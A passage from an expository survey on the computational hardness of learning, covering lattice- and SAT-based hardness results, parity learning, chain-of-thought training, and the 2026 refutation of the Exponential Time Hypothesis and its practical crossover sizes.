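where a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. The task is to find s. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would do it quickly. With them, each step of elimination combines equations and so enlarges the errors, until they drown out the answer. Regev proved that anyone who could solve typical LWE samples could also, with a quantum computer, find approximately shortest vectors in every lattice.

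A toy version of Regev's cipher has q = 101 and the secret s = (7, 20). The public key might include the samples (3, 10) with b = 20 and (12, 33) with b = 38, where the exact values of b would have been 19 and 37. To encrypt a 0, the sender adds some of the samples together. Adding these two gives (15, 43) with b = 58. To encrypt a 1, the sender also adds 50, about half of q, to b, which gives 108, or 7 modulo 101. The receiver knows s and computes 7 × 15 + 20 × 43 = 965, which is 56 modulo 101. Subtracting this from b modulo 101 gives 2 in the first case, which is close to 0, and 52 in the second, which is close to 50, so the receiver recovers the bit both times. An attacker who doesn't know s sees what look like random numbers.

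Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used Regev's ciphers in 2009 to study intersections of halfspaces, which are rules that output 1 only when all of several threshold units output 1. They showed that an intersection of n^c halfspaces, for any fixed c above zero, can carry out the decryption. A fast learner for such rules would therefore solve lattice problems that theorists believe to be hard. A network with one hidden layer can compute an intersection of halfspaces, so these networks are also hard to learn under the same assumption.

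The inputs in that proof are ciphertexts, which look nothing like ordinary data. Later results don't need such unusual inputs. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) drew the inputs from a standard bell-curve distribution. The label is a wave-like function of one hidden direction in the data, plus a little noise. Using a continuous version of LWE, they proved that learning this rule is as hard as worst-case lattice problems. If the noise is exponentially small, however, a lattice algorithm from 1982 learns certain rules of this kind in polynomial time. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and slightly noisy labels. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows, under a related assumption, that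 networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn even when the labels have no noise.

None of these theorems implies that the networks people train in practice are unlearnable, because the target network in each proof has weights chosen to encode a secret. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the learning bound "is only as strong as the cryptographic assumption" and the distribution that the cipher generates.

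### Hardness from random formulas

Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz developed a different approach in 2014 that starts from random satisfiability problems. A formula with 100 variables and 1,000 random three-variable clauses has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments of values, but the average number that satisfy it is about 10⁻²⁸. Such a formula almost certainly has no solution, but this probability doesn't prove that a particular formula has none. A refutation algorithm has to certify most random formulas as unsatisfiable without ever certifying a satisfiable one.

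Refuting a random formula becomes easier with more clauses, since they provide more chances to find a contradiction. For random k-SAT, where each clause has k entries, the known polynomial-time methods need roughly n^(k/2) clauses. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that better algorithms cannot reduce this number too far. Specifically, they assumed that for any fixed power d, there is some k for which no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random k-SAT formulas with n^d clauses.

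Their reduction turns the formula into labelled examples, so that any choice of values satisfying the formula gives a simple rule that fits them all. If the formula is random, the labels are almost pure noise and no learner can predict them. Training a learner and testing it on unseen examples therefore distinguishes satisfiable formulas from random ones. It follows that no efficient learner, even an improper one, can learn rules that join slightly more than log n "and" terms with "or". The same holds for intersections of slightly more than log n halfspaces, far fewer than the n^c that Klivans and Sherstov needed.

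The 2014 paper by Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz relied on a broader assumption about random problems with other kinds of clause. Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer refuted that assumption in 2015 by finding an algorithm that contradicted it. The algorithm did not refute the narrower assumption about random k-SAT, from which most of the learning results also follow.

Daniely and Gal Vardi obtained similar results in 2021 from local pseudorandom generators. These generators stretch a short random seed into a much longer string of bits that looks random to any fast program, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. Each example tells the learner which seed bits determine one output bit, and the label is that output bit. The hidden seed is the rule to be learned. A fast learner that could predict new output bits would show that the string was not random.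 Song and colleagues note that many results follow from assuming only that these generators exist, including the hardness of learning shallow ReLU networks on bell-curve inputs.

A change of distribution can make the same rules much easier to learn. In agnostic learning, no rule needs to fit the data perfectly, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. Daniely (2016) showed that this is intractable for a single halfspace when the distribution is arbitrary, assuming that random systems of parity equations are hard to refute. But when all inputs are equally likely and the learner may choose inputs and ask for their labels, *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives an algorithm that gets within ε of the best halfspace in time poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε). Earlier methods took n^poly(1/ε) steps. Neeman's algorithm is also proper, meaning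 that the rule it outputs is itself a halfspace.

### Parity and statistical queries

One important group of bounds needs no assumption because it applies only to learners restricted in how they use the data. In the statistical query model, which Kearns introduced in 1993, the learner can ask for the average of any function of the input and label, but it never sees individual examples. Each answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ, which would take about 1/τ² examples to achieve with real data.

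The standard hard case is parity. The label is odd or even depending on the number of ones in a hidden subset S of the n input bits, and all inputs are equally likely. Unless S contains just one bit, no single bit helps predict the label on its own, since the label is odd half the time whether that bit is 0 or 1. Knowing whether any group of bits other than S has an odd or even number of ones doesn't help either.

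The proof makes this precise. Write χ_S(x) for the label, as +1 or −1. Any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form g(x)χ_S(x), where g lies between −1 and 1. Only the average of the second part depends on S. Call it ĝ(S). Because different parities are uncorrelated, these averages satisfy

Σ_S ĝ(S)² ≤ 1.

At most 1/τ² subsets can therefore have an average whose absolute value exceeds τ. For all the others, an answer that treats ĝ(S) as zero is within the tolerance, so the learner can't use it to determine which of them is the target. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible subsets, so in the worst case the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries.

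No future discovery can overturn this theorem, but a learner that looks at individual examples can avoid it easily. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, in which the unknown sᵢ is 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. With three bits, suppose the data are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0. The equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so S consists of the first and third bits. For n = 100, about 110 random examples will nearly always determine S, and Gaussian elimination needs only about a million steps to find it. This method uses information that averaging discards.

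Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, also uses averages over examples, so theorists often treat statistical-query bounds as evidence that it will struggle with the same problems. In practice, though, networks learn parities on a few bits.

### Parity with noise

Gaussian elimination can fail if even a few labels are wrong. In learning parity with noise (LPN), each label is wrong with some fixed probability, say 10%, and elimination works only if all the equations it uses are correct. With n = 500, a set of 500 equations is entirely correct with probability 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. LPN is essentially LWE with q = 2.

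Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better method in 2000. It uses far more examples than necessary so that it can combine very few of them at a time:

1. Divide the n bits into blocks. For n = 100, four blocks of 25 will do.
2. Collect several times 2²⁵ examples, which is well over 30 million. Many will match on the first block.
3. Add matching pairs modulo 2, which turns the first block into zeros.
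4. Do the same for the second and third blocks, leaving sums of eight original examples that involve only the last 25 bits.
5. Pick out the sums in which only one bit is on. The label of such a sum is a guess at whether that bit belongs to S.

Each guess is correct if an even number of the eight labels were wrong, which happens about 58% of the time. A majority vote over enough fresh guesses almost certainly gives the right answer, and rearranging the blocks gives the other bits of S. With the best choice of blocks, the running time is 2^(O(n/log n)), which is faster than the roughly 2ⁿ that statistical queries need but still far from polynomial.

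The algorithm also showed that a learner can handle noise without relying on averages. When the parity depends only on the first (log n)(log log n) bits, the algorithm learns it from noisy examples in polynomial time, which no statistical-query learner can do. The LPN assumption is that no algorithm solves the full problem in polynomial time.

### The state of the assumptions in December 2026

The hardness theorems for improper learning need their assumptions to hold only against polynomial-time algorithms. Cryptographers need much stronger guarantees, because an attack can make a cipher useless without running in polynomial time. An attack that weakens a cipher therefore often leaves the learning theorem intact.

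In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some versions of the lattice problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, variants of LWE with extra algebraic structure. It runs in n^(O(log n)) time when the number of structured components is fixed. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that these variants can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that designers add the structure to make ciphers more efficient, and that the attack exploits it.

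The learning theorems of Klivans and Sherstov and their successors use lattices without this structure. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems and no better classical attack on structured or unstructured systems. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence in favor of the unstructured systems.

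There has been some progress on unstructured LWE too. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) solves certain versions in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)). This is slightly subexponential, but ln ln n is only 2.6 when n is a million, so the running time still grows far faster than any polynomial. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-based attacks on LWE match or beat classical ones in some settings.

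AI agents helped set two factoring records in September 2026, for numbers of 862 and 896 bits. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* notes that the records took computing effort and did not undermine the mathematics behind RSA. There has been more progress in attacking the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, another basis for public-key ciphers. A Slovak-language news item, kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, describes an algorithm from researchers in Bochum that builds on the refutation of ETH. The algorithm takes time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))) for b-bit curves, where the best general methods had been exponential. This too is far slower than polynomial time, and the learning results described here don't depend on elliptic curves.

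The US National Security Agency said in early December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Officials see no immediate threat (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Until someone publishes the details, we can't tell whether the discoveries affect any assumption used in learning theory.

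A cipher can also be broken while the assumption behind it still holds. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. In every case, the failure came from how the designers had built on the assumption, and did not refute the assumption itself.

| Learning problem | Learners covered | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
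|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a three-unit network (Blum and Rivest) or a single ReLU (Goel and colleagues) | Proper | P ≠ NP | Unproved, widely believed |
| Exponential running times for ReLU training (Goel and colleagues; Froese and colleagues) | Proper | Gap-ETH or ETH for some bounds | False since October 2026 |
| Boolean formulas and finite automata (Kearns and Valiant) | All | RSA or factoring is hard | No published polynomial-time classical attack; false for quantum computers |
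| Intersections of n^c halfspaces (Klivans and Sherstov) | All | Unstructured lattice problems are hard | No published polynomial-time attack |
| Shallow ReLU networks on bell-curve inputs | All | LWE relatives or local pseudorandom generators | No published polynomial-time attack on the general assumptions |
| "Or" of "and" terms; intersections of few halfspaces (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz) | All | Random k-SAT is hard to refute | No published polynomial-time attack; a broader version fell in 2015 |
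| Parity with noise | All | LPN is hard | Best general growth still about 2^(O(n/log n)) |
| Parity from averages (Kearns) | Statistical-query | None | Proved; Gaussian elimination avoids it |

A practical polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would break every assumption in the table that still stands. An attack on one cryptographic problem would do much less. For example, if unstructured lattice problems turned out to be easy, Klivans and Sherstov's proof that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn would fail, but learning them would still be hard if random k-SAT is hard to refute.

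## Why do neural networks learn things that theory calls hard?

A hardness theorem can be correct and still have no practical effect. Most of the theorems above concern the hardest problems in a large family and a learner that gets only labelled examples. Real problems are seldom the hardest ones, and engineers often give a learner more than labelled examples or accept an imperfect answer.

### Satisfiability solvers

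3-SAT is NP-hard, yet programs called SAT solvers solve many of the formulas that engineers care about. Chip designers use them to check whether any input could make a circuit give a wrong output, and the formulas for these checks can have over a million variables. 3-SAT is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete, and Fortnow describes NP-completeness today as "a starting point to try other approaches".

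Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values this forces, and learns from any contradiction. Suppose a formula with a million variables includes the clauses

(not-a or b), (not-a or not-b or c), (not-b or not-c).

If the solver sets a to true, the first clause forces b to be true and the second then forces c to be true, which violates the third. The solver traces the contradiction back to a and adds the clause "not-a" to the formula, which rules out half of all possible assignments. Researchers only partly understand why formulas from real circuits are so much easier to solve than the worst case. One likely reason is that each part of a circuit interacts directly with only a few others, so short chains like this one are common.

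In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the kind of reasoning these solvers use, needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon in each. The formula for 21 pigeons and 20 holes has only 420 variables, but a solver that relies on clause learning alone will generally fail on it. Haken's lower bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but chip designers can mostly ignore it because their formulas rarely contain a large pigeonhole problem.

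Accepting an imperfect answer sometimes helps too. A random choice of values satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses of a 3-SAT formula on average, since only one of the eight combinations of values for a clause's three variables violates it. But Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even for satisfiable formulas. People who train neural networks also accept imperfect answers, since they use any weights that predict well. This often avoids the NP-hardness results for training, but not the cryptographic theorems.

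### Gradient descent on sparse parity

Parity is a good test of what networks can do with a hard problem, because a learner that has found all but one of the relevant bits still predicts no better than chance. In the sparse version, the label is the parity of k hidden bits out of n. A learner that uses only averages over the data needs on the order of n^k queries, though about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the bits.

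Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on inputs of n random bits, of which only k were relevant, with n set to 10, 20 or 30 and k to 2, 3 or 4. They tried 15 main network configurations and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, with at least one of four learning rates, gradient descent found the relevant bits within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k.

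These networks learned about as slowly as the lower bound requires, so they didn't break it. Learning was still manageable because n^k is modest when k is small (with n = 30 and k = 4, it is only 810,000) and each training step computes many averages at once.

Barak and colleagues found that the networks' weights improved throughout training, even though the error usually stayed near 50% for most of it and then fell suddenly, as if a blind search had got lucky. A single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 shows how this can happen, with each bit written as +1 or −1. The first training step changes weight i in proportion to the average of y·xᵢ, where y is the label and inputs whose bits sum to less than zero count as 0. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves the parity of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product is the parity of k + 1 bits. Whether the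 sum is positive correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits, so the relevant weights change more. With n = 101 bits and k = 2, the averages are about 0.040 in magnitude for the relevant bits and 0.0004 for the others.

The difference shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. In the experiments, training time also grew faster at larger n. Gradient descent therefore finds small hidden parities but cannot feasibly find large ones from the final labels alone.

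### Supervised intermediate steps

Adding intermediate results to the training data can make a hard task efficiently learnable. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied parities in which half of the input bits are relevant. They gave the network the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the answer. They proved that a simple recurrent network trained with these intermediate labels learns the task in a polynomial number of steps. Full gradient descent needs exponentially many steps without the labels.

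They also tested a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It learned the task easily with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing about 32-bit inputs after more than two million steps. Their theorem extends to every function in P, because a circuit can compute any such function and the output of each gate can serve as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned from the final labels alone.

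Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of k input bits, where k is a power of two, in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate values. In their experiments with 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples, a network trained only on final answers did no better than chance. Another network, which had to generate its own intermediate values during training, improved at the early steps, but its mistakes accumulated and its final answers were also no better than chance. Adding a check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable solved the problem.

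With n = 1,000 and k = 10, far beyond the sizes that Barak and colleagues tested, there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten bits. Suppose that each example also shows the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on. A learner can find the first pair by testing 499,500 candidates and then add one bit at a time, with fewer than 1,000 candidates for each, for a total of about 507,000. The table gives rough calculations for noiseless labels, assuming a billion operations per second and one operation per candidate tested.

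| Method | Examples | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every set of ten bits | 100 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8 million years |
| Gradient descent, if it takes n^k steps | Fresh ones at each step | 10³⁰ | 32 trillion years |
| Gaussian elimination | 1,010 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| Search with one hint, the parity of five of the ten bits | 65 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 4.5 hours |
| Search with every running parity | 40 | 507,000 | Half a millisecond |

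A single hint thus cuts the search time from millions of years to an afternoon, though that time still grows like n^(k/2). Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of hints can give the same exponential gain as a full set.

The worked examples can also be rare. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to give the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training sequences showed the running parity, and the rest contained only the answer. After about ten million sequences, the models' most likely output was still a short answer that was right half the time. But they had learned to work the problem out correctly, and did so in about a quarter of randomly sampled outputs. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made these long outputs more common, and accuracy soon reached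 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of this setting, the method is efficient unless the share of worked examples is exponentially small.

A network trained with intermediate steps can later learn to answer without writing them out. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed the steps from the training data one at a time. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer ends up computing the parity directly, which it could not feasibly have learned from answers alone. In related experiments where transformers tracked a changing state, accuracy on inputs unlike the training data fell as the networks skipped more steps.

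### Structure that makes a target learnable

Networks also learn things for which nobody has written out the intermediate steps, and much of the explanation lies in the data. As *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) explains, classic hardness proofs embed a problem such as factoring in the distribution of the examples. There is no reason to expect such a problem in ordinary data, and even a small departure from the hard distribution can make a task easy.

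Parity can stop being hard to learn when the input distribution changes. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) describes an unbalanced distribution of input bits that reveals which bits determine the parity, so that networks can provably learn it. A simpler imbalance has a similar effect. In the case with n = 1,000 and k = 10, suppose each bit is +1 in 90% of the examples instead of half. Each relevant bit then has a covariance of about 0.05 with the label, while the irrelevant bits have none. Simple averages over about 20,000 examples are enough to identify all ten relevant bits.

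The fact that real tasks break down into simple parts cannot fully explain the success of deep networks. Every efficiently computable function breaks down in this way, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out that a network may be able to represent such a function efficiently without being able to learn it efficiently. For example, a ten-bit parity can be computed as a sequence of nine two-bit parities, but the final label doesn't reveal these simple steps.

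A staircase function does give such signs. One example is

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

Here x₁ alone correlates with y, so a learner can find it first. It can then look for a second bit whose product with x₁ correlates with y, and keep adding bits one at a time. With 1,000 input bits, this takes about 10,000 tests, even though the last term is the same ten-bit parity that was hard to find by itself.

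Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues propose a general version of this idea in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026). In their simplified model of training, each layer picks out the combinations of its inputs that have the strongest simple correlations with the label and passes them to the next layer. A target is efficiently learnable if every stage produces such a correlation. They turned the model into a training procedure and tested it on telling animals from vehicles in small photographs. With little data or training time, it did better than gradient descent applied one layer at a time. The result supports the model as a description of the early stages of learning, but doesn't prove that full-scale training works the same way.

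The signs can also come from other labels. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers a hierarchy in which the lowest labels are simple functions of the input and each higher label is a simple function of lower ones. In a picture, "dark region" and "curved line" might help define "wheel", which helps define "car". Daniely proved that gradient descent, applied layer by layer to a standard type of deep network, learns all the labels in polynomial time without being given the hierarchy. The output of any polynomial-size circuit becomes learnable with a suitable set of extra labels.

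Daniely suggests that people unintentionally supplied a vast set of such labels, from very simple to very complex, when they created the internet, and that language models succeed largely because of them. This is plausible but unproven. The theorem requires every training example to have all its correct labels, but real examples usually have only one.

### What the abilities of 2026 systems show

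Language models have long trained on worked steps, because people explain their reasoning in much of the training text. Wies and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a model added eight-digit numbers correctly about 35% of the time when trained on answers alone, and more than 99% of the time when also trained on the intermediate calculations.

In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Finding a formal proof of limited length is a search problem in NP, since a computer can quickly check a proposed proof. Fortnow notes that an efficient algorithm for NP problems would find every such proof, but AI systems found these without one. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own informal proofs, and he now writes that he failed to imagine it would find the proofs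 themselves within five years. Outside codebreaking, he has trouble naming real-world problems that people would still need P = NP to solve.

Computers have found such proofs even though proof search is hard in theory. The theorem still holds, because it concerns every statement that has a short proof, and a few famous successes don't give us a method for all of them. The successes are good evidence that human mathematics has structure that a learner can exploit, but we can infer very little from them about whether P equals NP or whether the problems behind modern ciphers are easy. Codebreaking is a natural exception to this kind of success, because cryptographers try to remove the structure that a learner could use.

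### Failures on easy questions

The same systems still make mistakes on questions that most people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a model had to get all four variants right on four tries each, these five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

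Some failures were consistent across models. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and in 8% the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what had changed. More reasoning helped far more on symbolic questions than on visual ones. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on vision.

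The test was designed to find failures and includes only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly with one try at each. But the kinds of question that people found hardest tended to be the easiest for models. This difference gives some support to van Rooij and colleagues' view that AI systems are less like humans than they look. The results also show that a high average can hide consistent failures, since a learner can meet the PAC standard of being right on nearly all inputs and still fail every time on a few.

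These failures are weak evidence for a computational limit. Counting mugs takes very little computation, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on the strict measure. If there were a real limit, the computation needed would rise steeply with the size of the task, whichever method people tried. Gradient descent shows this pattern when learning parity from final answers alone. Wies and colleagues allowed up to 300,000 training steps for 16 bits and two million for 18, and at 32 bits the network learned nothing. Nobody has shown a similar pattern for the questions in Humanity's First Exam.

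## What did the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis change?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a standard assumption behind hardness proofs for 27 years, and most experts believed it. In October 2026 an unforeseen algorithm refuted it, which is clearly the kind of event the breakthrough objection predicts. The refutation had large effects on theory, but it has not yet helped anyone solve a 3-SAT formula faster.

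### What ETH and SETH said

If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, but one that takes 2^√n steps might still exist. For 10,000 variables, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, against 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for trying every assignment. Researchers wanted to know how much faster than trying every assignment an algorithm could be.

Better 3-SAT algorithms had steadily lowered the constant in the exponent of the running time, but the exponent had always stayed proportional to n, the number of variables. An algorithm from 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, as Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). By August 2026 the record was 1.307032ⁿ, or about 2^(0.386n), according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the problem. For 100 variables, that is about 400 billion steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every assignment.

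In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, building on their work with Francis Zane, proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in 2^(cn) steps. The strong form, SETH, is about k-SAT, where clauses have up to k entries. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. For example, if SETH is true, there is some k for which 2^(0.99n) steps are not enough. SETH implies ETH.

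A reduction carries such a bound from 3-SAT to another problem, and the strength of the result depends on how much the reduction enlarges the input. The triangle construction in the first section turns m clauses into a network of 3m points, so ETH implied that the independent set problem takes time exponential in the number of points. Other reductions square the size of the input, such as the one from 3-SAT to finding a closed tour that visits every point of a planar network exactly once. A planar network is one that can be drawn flat with no links crossing. For this problem, ETH ruled out only algorithms faster than roughly 2^√n, where n is the number of points. Many such bounds matched the best known algorithms, so researchers could stop looking for much faster ones.

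SETH supported similar claims about problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms. For example, two lists of zeros and ones are orthogonal if they never both have a one in the same position. If SETH holds, no method for finding an orthogonal pair among n long lists is much faster than comparing all pairs. Some lower bounds on attention, a basic operation in language models, also relied on SETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that the literature contains hundreds or even thousands of lower bounds based on ETH.

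### Two refutations

OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic released its own shortly afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both companies' algorithms work for clauses of any fixed length, and both count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

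2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c > 0. This refutes ETH and therefore SETH.

Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check doesn't show that the theorem states the intended result, so people still have to read the statement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper.

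Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds. Fortnow and Gasarch recommend starting with O'Donnell's. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) mentions another proof, by Mazor and Pass, and *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) refutes the hypothesis using yet another approach.

### How the algorithm works

Kintali's proof is a simplified form of OpenAI's. Its abstract, which Cook quotes, lists four ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation.

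Sparsification reduces the number of clauses. A 3-SAT formula with n variables can have on the order of n³ clauses, which is too many for the later steps. Suppose a hundred clauses contain "a or b", such as (a or b or c) and (a or b or d). In some solutions a or b is true, and for these the single clause (a or b) can replace all hundred. In all other solutions a and b are both false, so the third entry in each of the hundred clauses must be true, which fixes up to a hundred variables. Splitting the problem repeatedly this way produces at most 2^(ηn) formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. The constant η can be arbitrarily small, though smaller values leave more clauses in each formula. The cases don't overlap, so the algorithm can count the solutions of each formula separately and add the results.

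Even in a sparse formula, one variable may occur in many clauses. The algorithm replaces such a variable with several copies and adds conditions that force the copies to be equal. Each copy then occurs only a few times, and the formula grows by at most a constant factor.

The number of solutions can then be written as a sum over a network, as *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) explains. The network has a point for each variable, a point for each clause, and a wire for each occurrence of a variable in a clause. Each wire carries a bit. A variable's point has the value 1 if all its wires carry the same bit, and a clause's point has the value 1 if the bits on its wires satisfy the clause. Otherwise the value is 0. The number of solutions is the product of all the points' values, summed over every possible setting of the wires.

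The example formula in the first section has three variables, each of which occurs in all three clauses. Its network has nine wires and therefore 512 settings. Only eight of these pass the equality tests, and five of the eight satisfy every clause, so the sum is 5.

Computing this sum term by term takes longer than trying every assignment. Spectral replacement changes it into a sum that takes less computation. According to *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), in OpenAI's version the inputs to the clauses depend on an adjustable number t, and the algorithm adds parity checks from an expander code. An expander is a network that has few links but is hard to cut into large separate pieces. Mathematicians measure this property by the network's eigenvalues, or spectrum. In an expander code, each check involves only a few bits, but even a small number of wrong bits violates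 many checks.

The changed sum is no longer the number of solutions, but it depends on t simply enough that a limited number of its values determine the rest. Rational interpolation uses those values to recover the original sum. As a much simpler example, suppose the changed sum is a quadratic polynomial in t and equals 6, 9 and 14 at t = 1, 2 and 3. The only such polynomial is t² + 5, so if t = 0 corresponds to the original sum, the formula has five solutions. Rational interpolation does the same for ratios of polynomials.

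*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes the algorithm as a sum over K nodes with a bundle of wires between every two. The algorithm rewrites the equality tests on some wires as a combination of added and subtracted terms, each of which takes little computation in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

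Each extra level of merging squares the number of nodes required, K, and multiplies the exponent per wire bit by 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. This explains the √log n in the bound, while the log log n comes from the density of the formulas that sparsification produces. The exponent falls slowly as K grows. Dividing it by ten requires multiplying log K by 100, which means raising K to the hundredth power.

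### How large a formula has to be

If the constant hidden in the bound is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent divided by n is log log n / √log n. This equals 1 at n = 2¹⁶, which is no better than trying every assignment. It falls to 0.75 at n = 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 at n = 2²⁵⁶. The older methods achieve 0.386 at every size, and the new bound reaches that level only near n = 2⁵⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

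The true constants are much worse. Majdoddin reports a remark in Anthropic's paper that its bound for formulas with m clauses beats trying every assignment only when log m exceeds 8,000, or more than about 10²⁴⁰⁸ clauses. A press article, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), puts the crossover higher, above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. That is close to the 2³³⁸⁵⁸, or about 10¹⁰¹⁹², that Majdoddin calculated for counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. The crossover for 3-SAT in general is far larger.

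| Algorithm and type of formula | Size below which it brings no gain |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as many clauses as variables | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
| Anthropic's, any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |
| OpenAI's, main version | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |
| OpenAI's, version with the best bound | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses |

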